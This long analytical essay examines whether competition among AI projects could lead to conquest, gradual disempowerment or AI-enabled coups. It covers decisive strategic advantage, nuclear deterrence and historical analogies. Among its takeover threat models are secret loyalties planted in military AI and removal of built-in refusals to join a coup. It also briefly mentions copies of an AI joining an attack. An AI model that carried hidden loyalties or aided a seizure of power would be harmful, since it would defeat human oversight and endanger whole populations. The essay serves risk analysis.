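Even if gathering power helps a project grow, the effect might be too slow to matter. Suppose projects that gather power start with 1% of the market. To reach half, their share must grow 99-fold relative to everyone else's. This takes about 48 years if they grow 10% faster than the rest each year, and fewer than seven if they double relative to the rest each year.

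| Growth advantage per year | Years from 1% to half the market | Years from 1% to 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 462 | 683 |
| 10% | 48 | 71 |
| 50% | 11 | 17 |
| 100% | 6.6 | 9.8 |

Most of the change comes late. With a 10% advantage, the power-gatherers still have only 9% of the market after 24 years, halfway through. This leaves other people plenty of time to respond, though the danger may not look urgent during those years.

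Hendrycks points out that selection depends on the number of generations rather than years, and that AI could pass through many generations quickly. If the 10% advantage compounded every week, the power-gatherers would have half the market in 48 weeks. Software can change that fast, but contracts, power stations and chip factories change more slowly, so a real market would probably shift at a speed somewhere in between.

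The table assumes a constant advantage. In practice, the advantage might shrink as the power-gatherers run out of cautious competitors to exploit, or as their victims join forces against them. A company with half the market may also still have to obey courts and can still lose its customers, so the selection route leads to conquest only if the winners then turn their power into control that nobody can undo.

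### Who does the selecting?

Eric Drexler compares AI development to breeding dogs and cattle because developers choose which AI to keep and customers choose which to buy, whereas lions evolved without a breeder. If buyers prefer obedient AI, competition will make AI more obedient.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a case that supports both sides. In early 2023 Microsoft's Bing Chat sometimes behaved like a volatile and hostile character who called itself Sydney. Fascinated users posted their conversations online, and later models learned from them. A few lines of prompting could then bring out much the same character in another company's model. An unwanted trait had spread because it caught people's attention. But AI companies now usually adjust their products to prevent such behaviour, as a breeder would.

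Regulators can do the same for traits that customers don't mind. If power-gatherers grow by 10% relative to the rest each year, regulators can cancel the advantage by shutting down 9% of them each year. If power-gatherers double relative to the rest each year, regulators have to shut down half. Modest enforcement can therefore cancel a modest advantage, if it starts early and regulators can tell which projects to shut down.

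Hendrycks replies that customers can reward only what they notice. An AI that only appears useful may sell as well as one that is useful, and people who train AI by rewarding answers they believe are true will also reward false answers that they believe. He accepts that companies can make some money from safety but thinks the demand for performance outweighs this.

A more serious problem is that buyers choose AI that obeys them. A company will soon get rid of an AI that insults its customers, but it has less reason to get rid of one that quietly damages a competitor. Breeders have likewise produced fighting dogs as well as sheepdogs. Courts can protect the competitor within a country, but when states compete, the buyers are governments and armies, and no regulator has authority over them. Selection for obedience could therefore produce AI that is very good at gathering power for its owner.

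Another objection is that selection needs variation, and copies of one model hardly differ. If a few models do nearly all the world's work, there is little variation to select from. Hendrycks himself cites the statistician Ronald Fisher's theorem that the speed of adaptation is proportional to the amount of variation. There is little variation in his optimistic story, where one trustworthy company sells a safe AI so cheaply that nobody builds another.

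Identical copies can still have very different owners and instructions. Hendrycks expects users to give their AIs different goals and limits, and less scrupulous companies to choose weaker limits. If those companies grow, others will copy their instructions, which takes only minutes. Ruthless uses of AI then spread while the model stays the same, and every copy can be a task-limited system that does what its owner asked. This version suits the argument from competition better than Hendrycks's own, because it needs no selfish AI. A limit that the developer builds into the model and no owner can remove would help, because it removes one of the differences that selection acts on.

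### Many bounded services

Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* offers an alternative to both the tool and the all-purpose agent. It describes advanced AI as a large collection of services, each performing a bounded task with bounded resources in a bounded time. One service might design a chip, another test the design and a third estimate its manufacturing cost. Such services could also improve AI, so rapid progress wouldn't require a single system that rewrites itself. Gwern summarises the report as arguing that narrow tools will win economically despite the benefits of agency.

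If that is right, competition between projects would produce better services, but not an AI that accumulates power from one task to the next. A service that stops when its task is done gains nothing from resources it could only use later. Specialised services may also be cheaper and easier to test than a general agent.

Gwern's argument about speed applies to coordinating services. A project that lets an AI decide which service runs next and pass results between services will be faster than one that gives this job to a person. The resulting system could behave much like a single agent even if every part is narrow. The July incident also gives reason not to rely on bounded assignments, since each copy that joined the attack had only one small task. Drexler could fairly answer that OpenAI hadn't properly limited what the copies could reach, even though it had bounded the task.

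He does not claim that services would make agents harmless or rare. *Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents* quotes him as saying of concerns about agents that "their importance is assumed, not debated". The services model therefore offers a plan that a careful project could follow, and gives a reason to doubt that every project must build all-purpose agents to compete. It offers less protection against an owner who combines the services to defeat a rival.

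### Losing control without a conqueror

Competition might also lead people to lose control over society without any selfish AI, ambitious owner or attack. Kulveit and Douglas's group calls this gradual disempowerment, and argues that economies and states serve people fairly well partly because they depend on people. In the United States, wages and other payments for labour have made up around 60% of national output for over a century, and consumer spending accounts for about 70%. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, who can protest, strike or refuse orders.

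AI could remove institutions' dependence on people one decision at a time. A company that keeps strict human oversight loses business to one that lets AI decide. As AI replaces workers, people earn less and their spending has less influence on what gets produced. Governments come to rely on taxes from AI companies and have less need to listen to their citizens, as in some states that rely on oil revenue. Police forces and armies that run on AI need fewer people who might disobey.

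Kulveit and colleagues argue that the obvious remedy, voting for governments that share out the wealth and regulate AI, makes citizens dependent on the state just as it needs them less. Companies that profit from AI can also spend their growing wealth on lobbying and on shaping public opinion. People might live comfortably, richer than today, but be unable to influence much that matters. In the worst case, AI would outcompete people for land and energy until people could not meet their basic needs.

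Kulveit and colleagues stress that none of this requires a deliberate power grab by AI, and that it can happen while each system follows its instructions. Task-limited systems could therefore lead to disaster in a way that the five-step argument leaves out. This isn't conquest, because people hand over their power without being forced, through purchases, budgets and promotions. But people may be unable to reverse either outcome.

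Guards, treaties and threats of retaliation can deter an attacker, but they don't stop a company from replacing its managers with AI to save money. The likelihood of this slow loss of control depends on whether voters and owners notice it while they can still act. They have restrained powerful industries before, though usually while those industries still needed human labour.

Gradual disempowerment could also make conquest easier. If competition had led a state to replace most of its soldiers, officials and police officers with AI, whoever gained command of that AI could take over with very little help.

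## Could one project get far enough ahead to conquer?

If one project tries to conquer the others and their AI is nearly as good as its own, they can join forces against it. *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (Kokotajlo, 2019) describes this as a common reason for thinking that no single project will dominate. If this reasoning is right, step 4 of the argument from competition fails. But joining forces would not help if one project got far enough ahead, or if somebody took over a state from inside before other projects could react.

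### What a decisive lead requires

Bostrom popularized the term "decisive strategic advantage" in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. A project with such a lead over all its rivals could never use it, because its leaders were too cautious or too ethical, or could try to use it and fail through bad luck.

Better AI is only the start. The project also needs time to turn it into weapons, break-ins or political control, and it has to finish before its rivals can answer. Suppose the leader is L months ahead. It needs T months to turn its new ability into usable force, and W months to win. Its rivals gain the same ability L months after the leader and then need R months to build a defence. The leader wins in time if

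T + W < L + R

Suppose the leading project is four months ahead of its rivals and needs 18 months to build an army of drones, then three more to win with it. It would win in month 21. If its rivals start four months later and also need 18 months to build a defence, they would be ready in month 22, just too late. If they need only 12 months, they would be ready in month 16, before the leader has built its army. An attack that needs only software might take a month from start to finish, so a four-month lead would be more than enough.

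But rivals can respond without catching up first. Drone factories are hard to hide, and a government that sees them going up can start preparing with whatever AI it has. A rival with nuclear weapons may already be able to respond.

### Would the leader pull away?

Bostrom thought this would depend on how fast AI went from roughly human ability to far beyond it. If that took days, the first project would probably finish before any other had begun. If it took decades, many projects would go through the change at the same time.

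For cases in between, he gave an example based on the "crossover", his term for the point after which an AI does most of the work of improving itself. Suppose a project takes nine months to reach the crossover and three more to reach superintelligence, while its nearest rival is six months behind. The leader then reaches superintelligence three months before the rival even reaches the crossover. In past technology races, the runner-up was typically between a few months and a few years behind, so a six-month lead would not be unusual. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Amodei similarly worries that the leader may be hard to catch once each generation of AI can build the next.

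The economist Robin Hanson argued against this picture in a 2008 debate with Yudkowsky. He thought progress comes mostly from many small improvements all over the economy, which spread through trade and imitation, so one team would not outgrow the rest of the world. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, made a related argument in 2018. He wrote that before anyone builds an extremely powerful AI, people will already be widely using one that is slightly worse. He expected world output to double over some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. He doubted that one project would then dominate, perhaps because the runners-up could use their nearly equal AI to fight back, according to *Soft-hard takeoff*, a page on Issa Rice's wiki.

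An AI could still gain a decisive lead through gradual progress, as the researcher Kaj Sotala argued in 2016. He later pointed out that an AI could cause a catastrophe with much less power than it would need to rule the world. Its owner could also use that lesser power to threaten others into making concessions.

Kokotajlo argued for the same conclusion from history. He thought a 30-year technological lead was often too little for domination before the Industrial Revolution, but enough during and after it. If AI makes progress 10 to 100 times as fast, a lead of 0.3 to 3 years might be enough, and leads of that length are fairly common.

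He later withdrew this argument. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, he explains that he had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. If a project has 200 ideas that its rivals lack, and everyone gains 100 ideas a year, it is two years ahead. If shared discoveries then make everyone's progress ten times as fast, the same 200 ideas put it only about ten weeks ahead. The speedup also cuts the lead it needs for domination tenfold, so the project is no closer to domination than before.

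The correction matters less if the leader makes most of its discoveries itself and keeps them secret. Kokotajlo still thought it would probably be enough for one company to do 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a several-year takeoff. But a company that keeps its discoveries secret gives up sales, and competitors that sell theirs may outgrow it. Spies may also steal its discoveries, and Rendall and colleagues note that some researchers expect espionage to make any advantage short-lived.

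### How large are the leads?

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Every model at the top of the index since 2023 has come from the United States. Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months. American companies often overtake one another. In May 2024 a new model took Google DeepMind from about seven months behind the index's trend to slightly ahead of it.

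Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are not far behind either. Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best of them had lagged the best closed models by four months on average, or eight points on the index. The length of the lag depends on how one measures it, since gaining eight points would take about seven months at the average pace of 14 points a year that Epoch AI reports since September 2024. *How far behind are open models* argues that public tests understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two. But Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026) covers a Stanford report that puts the best American and Chinese models only 2.7% apart.

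The gap in hacking ability is more relevant to conquest. The UK government's AI Security Institute measured it in summer 2026. Its paper *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) reports that two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months before them. The gap was six to ten months in 2025. Lower prices may offset some of this lag, because attackers can make more attempts for the same money. In one simulated break-in, GLM-5.2 got as far as the older closed model Opus 4.5 at roughly half the price.

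It is unclear whether the gap is still closing. AISI warned that its result did not show whether open models would match the large jumps two closed models had made in April. AISI and its American counterpart later tested Kimi K3, another Chinese model. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* (2026), Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2 but was still well behind the best American models at attacking software. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the lag in hacking ability at six to seven months. Companies may also have stronger unreleased models, so the leader's real advantage could be larger than these figures.

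If a capability doubles every four months, a project four months ahead has twice as much of it as its rival, and a project a year ahead has eight times as much. The table shows the advantage at slower and faster rates of progress.

| Lead | Doubling every 12 months | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 1.3 times | 2 times | 16 times |
| 7 months | 1.5 times | 3.4 times | 128 times |
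| 12 months | 2 times | 8 times | 4,096 times |

If AI speeds up its own development, a lead that looks harmless today could therefore become very large. But the table assumes the lead stays the same number of months, and Kokotajlo points out that leads tend to shrink when everyone speeds up.

Eight times the measured capability also doesn't bring eight times the military power. AISI's simulated break-in involved about 20 computers that nobody was defending. In his chapter for Perry World House and RAND, Fearon points out that even with a brilliant design for a drone swarm, someone still has to build it in factories, solve production problems and get thousands of small decisions made by people who disagree. An army then has to learn to use it. He suspects that the greatest military advantage would go to whoever used AI to make their arms industry much more efficient, which depends on politics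 and organisation as well as on AI.

### Could AI defeat a nuclear deterrent?

Nuclear weapons are the main reason to doubt that a lead in AI would let one great power conquer another. Fearon stresses in his chapter that these weapons let a country destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army. North Korea has less than half of South Korea's population and a tiny economy, yet its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion. Fearon compares war before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the stronger side could win even if it cared less about the outcome. War between nuclear states is more like an auction, in which each side bids by accepting more risk of nuclear escalation. The weaker side may therefore win if it cares more.

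To escape this, a state would have to destroy all of its enemy's nuclear weapons before they could be used, or have a nearly perfect defence against them. Fearon considers both unlikely. An attacker would have to find submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and buried stores at the same moment. Thousands of sensors, missiles and people would have to work as planned the first time, with no way to test the attack in advance.

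Suppose the enemy has 200 weapons, each of which needs a separate strike. If each strike has a 99% chance of success, the chance of destroying all 200 is 13%. If each has a 99.9% chance, it is 82%, which leaves nearly one chance in five that the enemy can hit back. The enemy can also add decoys, use missiles that change course unpredictably, or hide small bombs in the attacker's country before a war. Fearon suggests that a state could smuggle in a bomb, since traffickers smuggle in so many drugs.

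Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, disagrees. According to the Institute for Law & AI, he claims that superintelligence could use sensors to find an adversary's nuclear weapons and billions of tiny drones to disable them. The institute is unsure whether he is right. Amodei is also unwilling to rely on nuclear deterrence. He suggests that AI might track submarines, manipulate the people who operate nuclear weapons, or hack the satellites that detect launches.

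An attack on the people or communications that control the weapons would avoid having to hit 200 separate targets. If every weapon depends on the same chain of command, one successful attack could disable them all. Fearon replies that states can isolate these systems from outside networks more thoroughly. He also expects any disruption to be temporary, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government before the enemy regained control. He is not sure what could be done against AI that could brainwash or blackmail a country's leaders.

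Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace also expect deterrence to survive, though the full title of their interview, *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won’t end nuclear deterrence*, includes "(probably)". The Lowy Institute's *Nuclear fallacy* argues instead that whoever gets advanced AI first would gain such a large advantage that mutual deterrence would break down. But it assumes that advantage, which Fearon denies. Rendall and colleagues doubt that people can settle the question, and compare trying to do so to gorillas pondering how humans might defeat them. If Rendall and colleagues are right, neither Fearon nor Aschenbrenner has good grounds for confidence.

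Even if Fearon is right, his argument applies mainly to countries that have nuclear weapons and any allies they would risk nuclear war to defend. He accepts that AI could help an army take territory from countries without that protection. Amodei adds that one country might take over another with surveillance and propaganda alone, so gradually that there would never be an obvious moment for a nuclear response.

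### Does better AI favour attack or defence?

The answer may change as AI improves. In *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe argued that as both sides invest more, attackers may gain at first and defenders later. For example, a small army cannot guard a long border, so an invader can find a gap. If both armies grow enough, the defenders can cover all of it.

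Garfinkel and Dafoe apply similar reasoning to flaws in software. Suppose a program has 100 flaws. The attacker finds a share *a* of them, while the defender finds and repairs a share *d*. If the searches are independent, the attacker is left with 100*a*(1 − *d*) usable flaws on average.

| Share the attacker finds | Share the defender repairs | Usable flaws left |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 9 |
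| 50% | 50% | 25 |
| 90% | 90% | 9 |
| 99% | 99% | 1 |
| 90% | 50% | 45 |

When both sides have equally good AI, moderate ability helps the attacker and very high ability helps the defender. If the attacker is ahead, as in the last row, it can benefit from its lead even with a technology that would favour defence if everyone had it. Since a single flaw may be enough for a break-in, the defender has to find nearly all of them.

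Fixes also have to reach users in time. Epoch AI reports that the open-weight model GLM-5.3 turned published fixes for six Firefox releases into working attacks before users had received them, at roughly $1,000 per attack. The model was months behind the best, but it could do this because the fixes showed where the flaws were.

Fearon guesses that AI will favour defence in battles over territory, because attackers have to expose themselves as they cross open ground. Cyberattacks might discourage war a little, since neither side could be sure that its own systems would work. But he thinks a side might gain a great advantage, at least for a while, if it could remove every intruder from its own networks while disabling the enemy's communications.

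Amodei has some hope that defenders can keep up with attackers in computer security, but says they will need comparable AI. So allies with good AI could protect a country that has none, if they are willing to share it in time.

### Can rivals copy a winning strategy?

Rivals with comparable AI might also keep up by copying whatever the leader does. In 2019 Christiano called a version of this idea the strategy-stealing assumption. It says that if an AI with bad aims can gain influence in some way, a group of people with similar resources can gain about as much by using AI that serves them. The name comes from a proof about games such as Hex, in which the second player can't have a winning strategy because the first player could use it instead.

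If this holds, a group that starts with 10% of the world's resources should be able to keep roughly that share. But copying gives no protection against a project that starts with most of the resources, or against an attack that succeeds before rivals know what to copy.

Christiano listed several ways the assumption could fail. People may not be able to build AI that reliably serves them. They may be easier to manipulate than an AI is, and because they need food and a liveable environment, some kinds of war are worse for them than for a machine. This last difference disappears if both sides are human owners with similar AI. But a law-abiding project still cannot copy one willing to blackmail officials or sabotage competitors without giving up the restraint that made it safer. And if attack is easier than defence, copying the leader's weapons lets both sides strike first without protecting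 either.

### Taking over from inside

In his review, Kokotajlo says he imagined a company taking over the American government through lobbying, activism and perhaps "some skullduggery", rather than fighting a war against it. Christiano had agreed that a major power, but not a company, might get far enough ahead to win a war easily. But a company that captured a government would also gain its army. Foreign rivals could do little to stop the company, especially if the country had nuclear weapons.

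Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups*, which the research organisation Forethought published in April 2025, that AI could replace the soldiers and officials who might refuse to help with a coup, if it did their work and obeyed only the plotters.

If each person a plotter needs has an independent 5% chance of refusing and exposing the plot, the chance that nobody does so is 0.6% with 100 people, 36% with 20, and 77% with five. Real soldiers don't decide independently, since many wait to see which side is winning, but a plotter who needs fewer people still gives fewer people the chance to stop the plot.

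Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe three ways in which AI could make a coup easier. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI that was openly loyal to him, then ignore the courts or cancel elections. Somebody who helped build military AI could give it a secret loyalty, which might pass to later models if the AI helped train them. The leaders of a project could also keep its most capable AI to themselves and use it to plan a coup, design weapons and break into government networks. Fearon cites their work when he argues that if AI really offered godlike powers, people couldn't trust even their own leaders with them.

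A project that tried to seize power would face several obstacles. Generals and legislators could object at every stage as an army handed its work over to AI. Independent testers might find that an AI had a secret loyalty. A company's exclusive access to a more capable AI might last only until its competitors caught up, which now usually takes months. Even after a successful coup, the new rulers would need power stations, hospitals and tax offices to keep working, and the people who run them could strike.

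These obstacles weaken as governments hand more work to AI. A built-in refusal to join a coup could replace the soldier who disobeys, and it might stop every copy of the AI from taking part. But the people who control the training have the best chance of removing that refusal, and they may be the ones plotting the coup.

Amodei shares this concern about automated armies. His main fear is "having too small a number of 'fingers on the button'", so that a handful of people could command a drone army without anyone else's cooperation. He also worries about surveillance that could find everyone who disagrees with a government, propaganda tailored to each person, and strategic advice from an AI he calls a "virtual Bismarck".

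He ranks the possible users by how much they worry him. The Chinese Communist Party comes first because it combines strong AI with an autocratic government and a high-tech surveillance state. Democracies with competitive AI are second, because their governments might get around the safeguards that stop them from using their armies and spies against citizens. Undemocratic countries with large data centres are third, because they could seize them and run AI that others developed. AI companies are last because, although they have the models, the expertise and many users, they lack a state's legitimacy and infrastructure.

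Amodei admits it is awkward for the head of an AI company to put companies on the list. He also has a stake in how the list is ranked, since Anthropic supplies AI to American defence and intelligence agencies and he wants democracies to stay ahead of China. A Chinese official would probably rank the dangers differently. However, a company might not remain the weakest of the four if it could secretly control a government.

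Amodei describes a future in which several powers have equally good AI, so none can conquer the others. People still lose their freedom, because each power uses its AI to control its own population. Citizens without powerful AI of their own would find their government very hard to overthrow, and its nuclear weapons or AI could deter anyone abroad who wanted to help them.

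## Would conquest pay?

A project that could conquer its rivals might still prefer to trade with them. Trade can bring in money every year without the risk of war or prison, and courts will enforce a company's contracts. If trade pays better than conquest, an owner who wants wealth has little reason to attack. An owner who wants power for its own sake, or who is afraid of its rivals, could still attack.

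### The case for trade

The journalist Norman Angell argued in *The Great Illusion* (1910) that conquest was no longer profitable because countries depended on each other for trade and credit. Two world wars followed, though Angell had claimed only that war was futile, not that it was impossible. Since 1945, states have rarely tried to conquer whole countries. The United Nations Charter forbids it, and when Iraq annexed Kuwait in 1990, a coalition drove it out within seven months. But the political scientist Dan Altman found in 2020 that states had kept seizing small pieces of territory. In 2022, Russia invaded Ukraine on a much larger scale.

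Modern wealth is also harder to seize than farmland or mines. Another political scientist, Stephen Brooks, argued in 1999 that conquerors would struggle to exploit economies that depend on knowledge and on production spread over many countries. Soldiers can occupy a laboratory, but its researchers may leave or stop producing new ideas. A trained AI model is easier to take because it is a file, but this also means that someone can steal a copy without conquest.

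Companies also have a reason to keep the peace because the law already protects what they own. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) propose giving AI systems the same rights as companies to make contracts, hold property and go to court. They expect this to reduce the risk of catastrophe because trade creates value over the long run and violence destroys it. An AI project run by a company already has these rights and would put them at risk by attacking. Salib and Goldstein admit that such rights are "not a panacea". The rights help least between states, which have no court above them.

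Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, gives another reason to expect trade. She argues that people get most of their power from the knowledge and tools society has accumulated, not from their own intelligence. Even with the brilliant mathematician John von Neumann, the Manhattan Project took about 100,000 people several years. An AI somewhat cleverer than a person would therefore gain more by selling its work than by building up a private stock of inventions, just as a household does. The same reasoning applies to a project with a few such AIs, but it is weaker for one that runs millions of copies, which might do as much research as a whole society.

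### Can a conqueror exploit a modern economy?

The political scientist Peter Liberman concluded in *Does Conquest Pay?* (1996) that ruthless invaders can profit from conquering industrial societies by repressing opposition and forcing people to collaborate. This challenged the idea that such societies are not worth conquering. He examined Germany's occupation of Belgium and northern France in the First World War and of nearly all of Europe in the Second. His other cases were the Allied occupation of Germany's Ruhr region in the 1920s, the Japanese empire, and the Soviet Union's economic relations with eastern Europe during the Cold War.

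Economic development helped the occupier. People in an industrial city depend on wages, rations and railways, so whoever controls these can punish resistance and reward cooperation. Liberman thought it conservative to count a conquered country as worth half as much as a committed ally of the same size. By that estimate, a conqueror that took over an economy as large as its own would have one and a half times its original resources.

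Conquest paid only if the occupier was willing to use force, put profit ahead of its other political aims and stayed long enough to benefit, and if the conquered society was developed enough to be worth exploiting. In a sceptical review, *Vassals can be good for you*, Danchev asked whether conquest was paying in Bosnia, Chechnya, Gaza or Sumatra. None of these was a rich industrial economy, so they hardly contradict Liberman. A better objection is that an occupation that is profitable year by year can still be part of a war that ruins the occupier. Germany and Japan lost their empires in such wars.

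Liberman also thought that conquest becomes more tempting when countries trade less, because the attacker has less trade to lose. Restrictions on selling AI chips could therefore make conquest more tempting to a country that cannot buy them.

### How likely must success be?

Suppose full control of a rival and its market is worth 100 to a project. Peaceful trade is worth T, and an attempt at conquest costs C whether or not it succeeds. If it fails, the project gets nothing and has still paid C. With a chance of success p, the attempt is worth 100p − C, so it beats trade when

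p > (T + C)/100

If successful conquest is worth 100, failure is worth nothing, trade is worth 40 and an attempt costs 10, conquest is better than trade only if its chance of success is above 50%. If AI cuts the cost to 2, that threshold falls to 42%. If AI also does the work that trading partners used to do, trade might be worth only 10, and the threshold falls to 12%. In this example, the drop in the value of trade therefore matters much more than the drop in the cost of attack.

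If failure also brings a penalty of F, because rivals retaliate or the project's leaders go to prison, the limit becomes (T + C + F)/(100 + F).

| Situation | No penalty | Penalty of 100 | Penalty of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trade worth 40, attempt costs 10 | 50% | 75% | 95% |
| Trade worth 40, attempt costs 2 | 42% | 71% | 95% |
| Trade worth 10, attempt costs 2 | 12% | 56% | 92% |

A heavy penalty can thus make up for nearly all the protection lost when trade shrinks, but only if the project expects to face it. If the project thinks it has a 50% chance of escaping a penalty of 100, the limit in the last row falls from 56% to 41%.

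Ruling unwilling people would use up some of the gains from conquest. If it used up half, full control would be worth 50. In the first case, without a penalty, conquest would then at best match trade. In the last case, the project would still need only a 24% chance of success.

Caution also favours trade. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne point out that anyone who dislikes risk would rather have a certain share of some resources, for example a tenth, than a one-in-ten chance of getting them all. They were comparing a world of many AIs with a world of one, but the point holds for projects too. Suppose a project values wealth by its square root, so that 100 is only twice as good as 25, and conquest would bring it either 100 or nothing. If the attempt used up no resources, the project would prefer 40 from trade unless conquest had more than a 63% chance of success. With only 10 from trade, that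 threshold falls to 32%.

### What AI might change

AI may make some attacks easier, since copies can look for weaknesses in thousands of networks at once. A war for territory would still need factories, weapons and time, and nuclear weapons could make it ruinous. So the fall in C from 10 to 2 is more plausible for sabotage or a coup than for a war between great powers.

People disagree more about trade. Kulveit and Douglas's group expects AI to replace human labour across the economy, which would leave a project with less reason to buy from others. Economists often reply with comparative advantage, the principle that two parties can gain from trade even if one is better at everything. A project whose AI writes software and reads contracts better than anyone might still pay people to read contracts, so that its computers can write more software. But the principle does not guarantee that the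 stronger party would gain more from trading than from taking the other's land, chips and electricity.

The economist Henry Thompson is more hopeful. His paper *Some economics of artificial super intelligence* (2025) models a superintelligence that doesn't care about people and wants something they own, such as zinc. It does best if it steals the zinc and goes unpunished, less well if it buys the zinc, and worst if it steals the zinc and people punish it. People will punish theft only if doing so leaves them better off than tolerating it, and in that case the superintelligence trades instead of stealing.

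The same condition applies when one project robs another. A thief that takes little enough may escape punishment because retaliating would harm the victim more than the loss did. This may help to explain why states still seize small territories.

Thompson then weakens the people's position step by step. If they cannot punish a superintelligence but can move to a rival one, it takes less from them to keep them from leaving. If they cannot leave either, a patient superintelligence still lets them keep part of what they produce, because it wants them to produce more next year. If it has no long-term interest in them, they can make it pay them in advance by threatening to produce only what they need to survive. Thompson concludes that the worst outcome requires a short-sighted superintelligence that people can neither punish nor escape.

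His patient ruler would let its subjects live, but it would still be a conqueror because they would not be free to remove it. The argument also depends on people producing something the ruler wants. If AI can mine zinc without them, the ruler has no reason to keep them productive, and threatening to stop working gives them no leverage.

AI could also make conquered territory easier to rule, as surveillance and automated police replace the many people an occupier now needs. And it could reduce the penalty for failure. Cappelen and colleagues note that deterrence depends on the two sides being roughly comparable in power, so a project far ahead of everyone else may have little to fear even if its first attempt at conquest fails.

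### The East India companies

The English and French East India companies were businesses with shareholders, and in the eighteenth century they fought each other for influence in India. The English company ended up ruling much of the country, so its history is a test of whether rivalry can lead a trading company to conquer territory.

From the 1670s both companies had trading posts in India, but for decades neither ruled much beyond its own settlements. In 1746, while Britain and France were at war, the French captured Madras, the main English post in the south-east. Joseph-François Dupleix, the French governor at Pondicherry, then lent soldiers to Indian princes fighting over thrones and received land and taxes in return. The English backed rival princes to keep the French from controlling the region. Trade could not easily pay for armies, so both companies wanted territory they could tax.

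Fear of the French also helped start the war in Bengal, India's richest province. The English were fortifying Calcutta, they said, to protect it from the French. Bengal's ruler, Siraj ud-Daulah, ordered them to stop, and when their response did not satisfy him, he captured the city in 1756. Robert Clive retook it, seized the nearby French post and defeated Siraj at Plassey in 1757. Clive had about 3,000 soldiers against perhaps 50,000, but much of Siraj's army stood aside because its commander, Mir Jafar, had agreed to take the throne with English help. In 1765 the Mughal emperor granted the company the right to collect Bengal's taxes.

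Rivalry alone was not enough to lead to conquest. The English company had already made war on the Mughal empire in the 1680s, lost, and paid to be allowed to trade again. By the 1750s the empire had broken up into competing states. The company also had the support of the British navy, Indian soldiers on its payroll, and powerful Bengali bankers as allies in the plot against Siraj. The French faced the same rivalry, but their company recalled Dupleix in 1754 because his wars cost too much.

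Historians disagree about what drove the conquest. P. J. Marshall stresses that nobody in London planned to conquer Bengal, and that Indian politics and the decisions of men on the spot mattered most. Sushil Chaudhury argues that the company's officials led the plot to save their private trading businesses, which were losing ground to French and Asian competitors. In *The Company-State* (2011), Philip Stern questions the idea that traders suddenly became rulers, since the company had run courts, collected taxes and governed towns since the seventeenth century. Of the three, Chaudhury gives commercial rivalry the largest role, but even in his account the officials were defending their own profits rather than the company's.

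Whether conquest pays depends on whose gains and losses are counted. Robert Clive received £234,000 from Mir Jafar, an enormous fortune at the time. The East India Company gained Bengal's taxes, but by 1772 it was close to bankruptcy, and the government lent it £1.4 million in return for more control over it. Bengalis fared far worse, because a famine in 1769–70 killed millions while the company went on collecting taxes.

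The leader of an AI project might face similar incentives. In the example where trade is worth 40 and an attempt costs 10, suppose the leader personally gets a tenth of the profits from trade, pays none of the cost and would hold all the power if the attempt succeeded. The project gains from an attempt only if the chance of success is above 50%, but the leader gains if it is above 4%. An attempt that would be a bad bet for the project can therefore still attract its leader, unless the leader expects to suffer if it fails.

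### Cortés and Pizarro

Daniel Kokotajlo uses the Spanish conquests in America to argue that a small group can defeat a much larger one without overwhelmingly better technology. In his account, Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men and conquered the Aztec empire, which had several million people, in about two years. Francisco Pizarro entered the even larger Inca empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers and took its emperor hostage. Kokotajlo credits better weapons, but also cunning and experience of earlier conquests. He warns that he is not a historian and that the cases prove nothing about AI.

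Critics answer that the Spanish conquered the Aztecs and Incas mainly because of disease. Smallpox had probably killed the Inca emperor and his heir before Pizarro arrived, and their deaths set off a civil war. Europeans failed to conquer most of Africa until the late nineteenth century, although many African societies had no better technology than the Aztecs or Incas. One difference was that Africans had more immunity to the diseases Europeans carried.

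Kokotajlo replies that smallpox reached the Aztec capital only after Cortés had fled it, and that it killed Cortés's allies too. He argues that even if disease had cut the American empires' strength by 90%, they would still have vastly outnumbered the Spanish. But an empire that loses its leaders and most of its people may also lose its ability to organise an army, so counting the survivors could exaggerate its strength. Kokotajlo adds a third case, the Portuguese commander Afonso de Albuquerque, who seized ports around the Indian Ocean without help from an epidemic, but ports are much easier to hold than empires.

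Local allies are just as important. In the final assault on the Aztec capital, Cortés had about 1,000 Spanish soldiers and between 80,000 and 200,000 local warriors, many from peoples who resented Aztec rule. Kokotajlo accepts this in *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors* and describes takeover as a diplomatic process in which each victory brings more allies. The Spanish later broke their treaties with their local allies and ruled them as well.

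Spain had allies who made the conquest cheaper, and it profited more by using institutions that were already there. In the discussion after Kokotajlo's talk, one participant noted that the Spanish at first left most local rulers in place and took over existing systems of tribute and forced labour. Within a generation, Spain was extracting huge sums. A project that captured a working government could save costs in the same way, whereas one that destroyed its rival's economy would have to rebuild it.

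The conquistadors also had little trade to lose and faced no outside power that would punish them for attacking. One reader of Kokotajlo's essay asked why small groups so rarely take over countries now, and suggested three reasons: leading states might punish an attempt, people in power may not want the risk, and there may be little to gain. These correspond to the penalty, the caution and the value of control in the example above.

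### When both sides would lose by fighting

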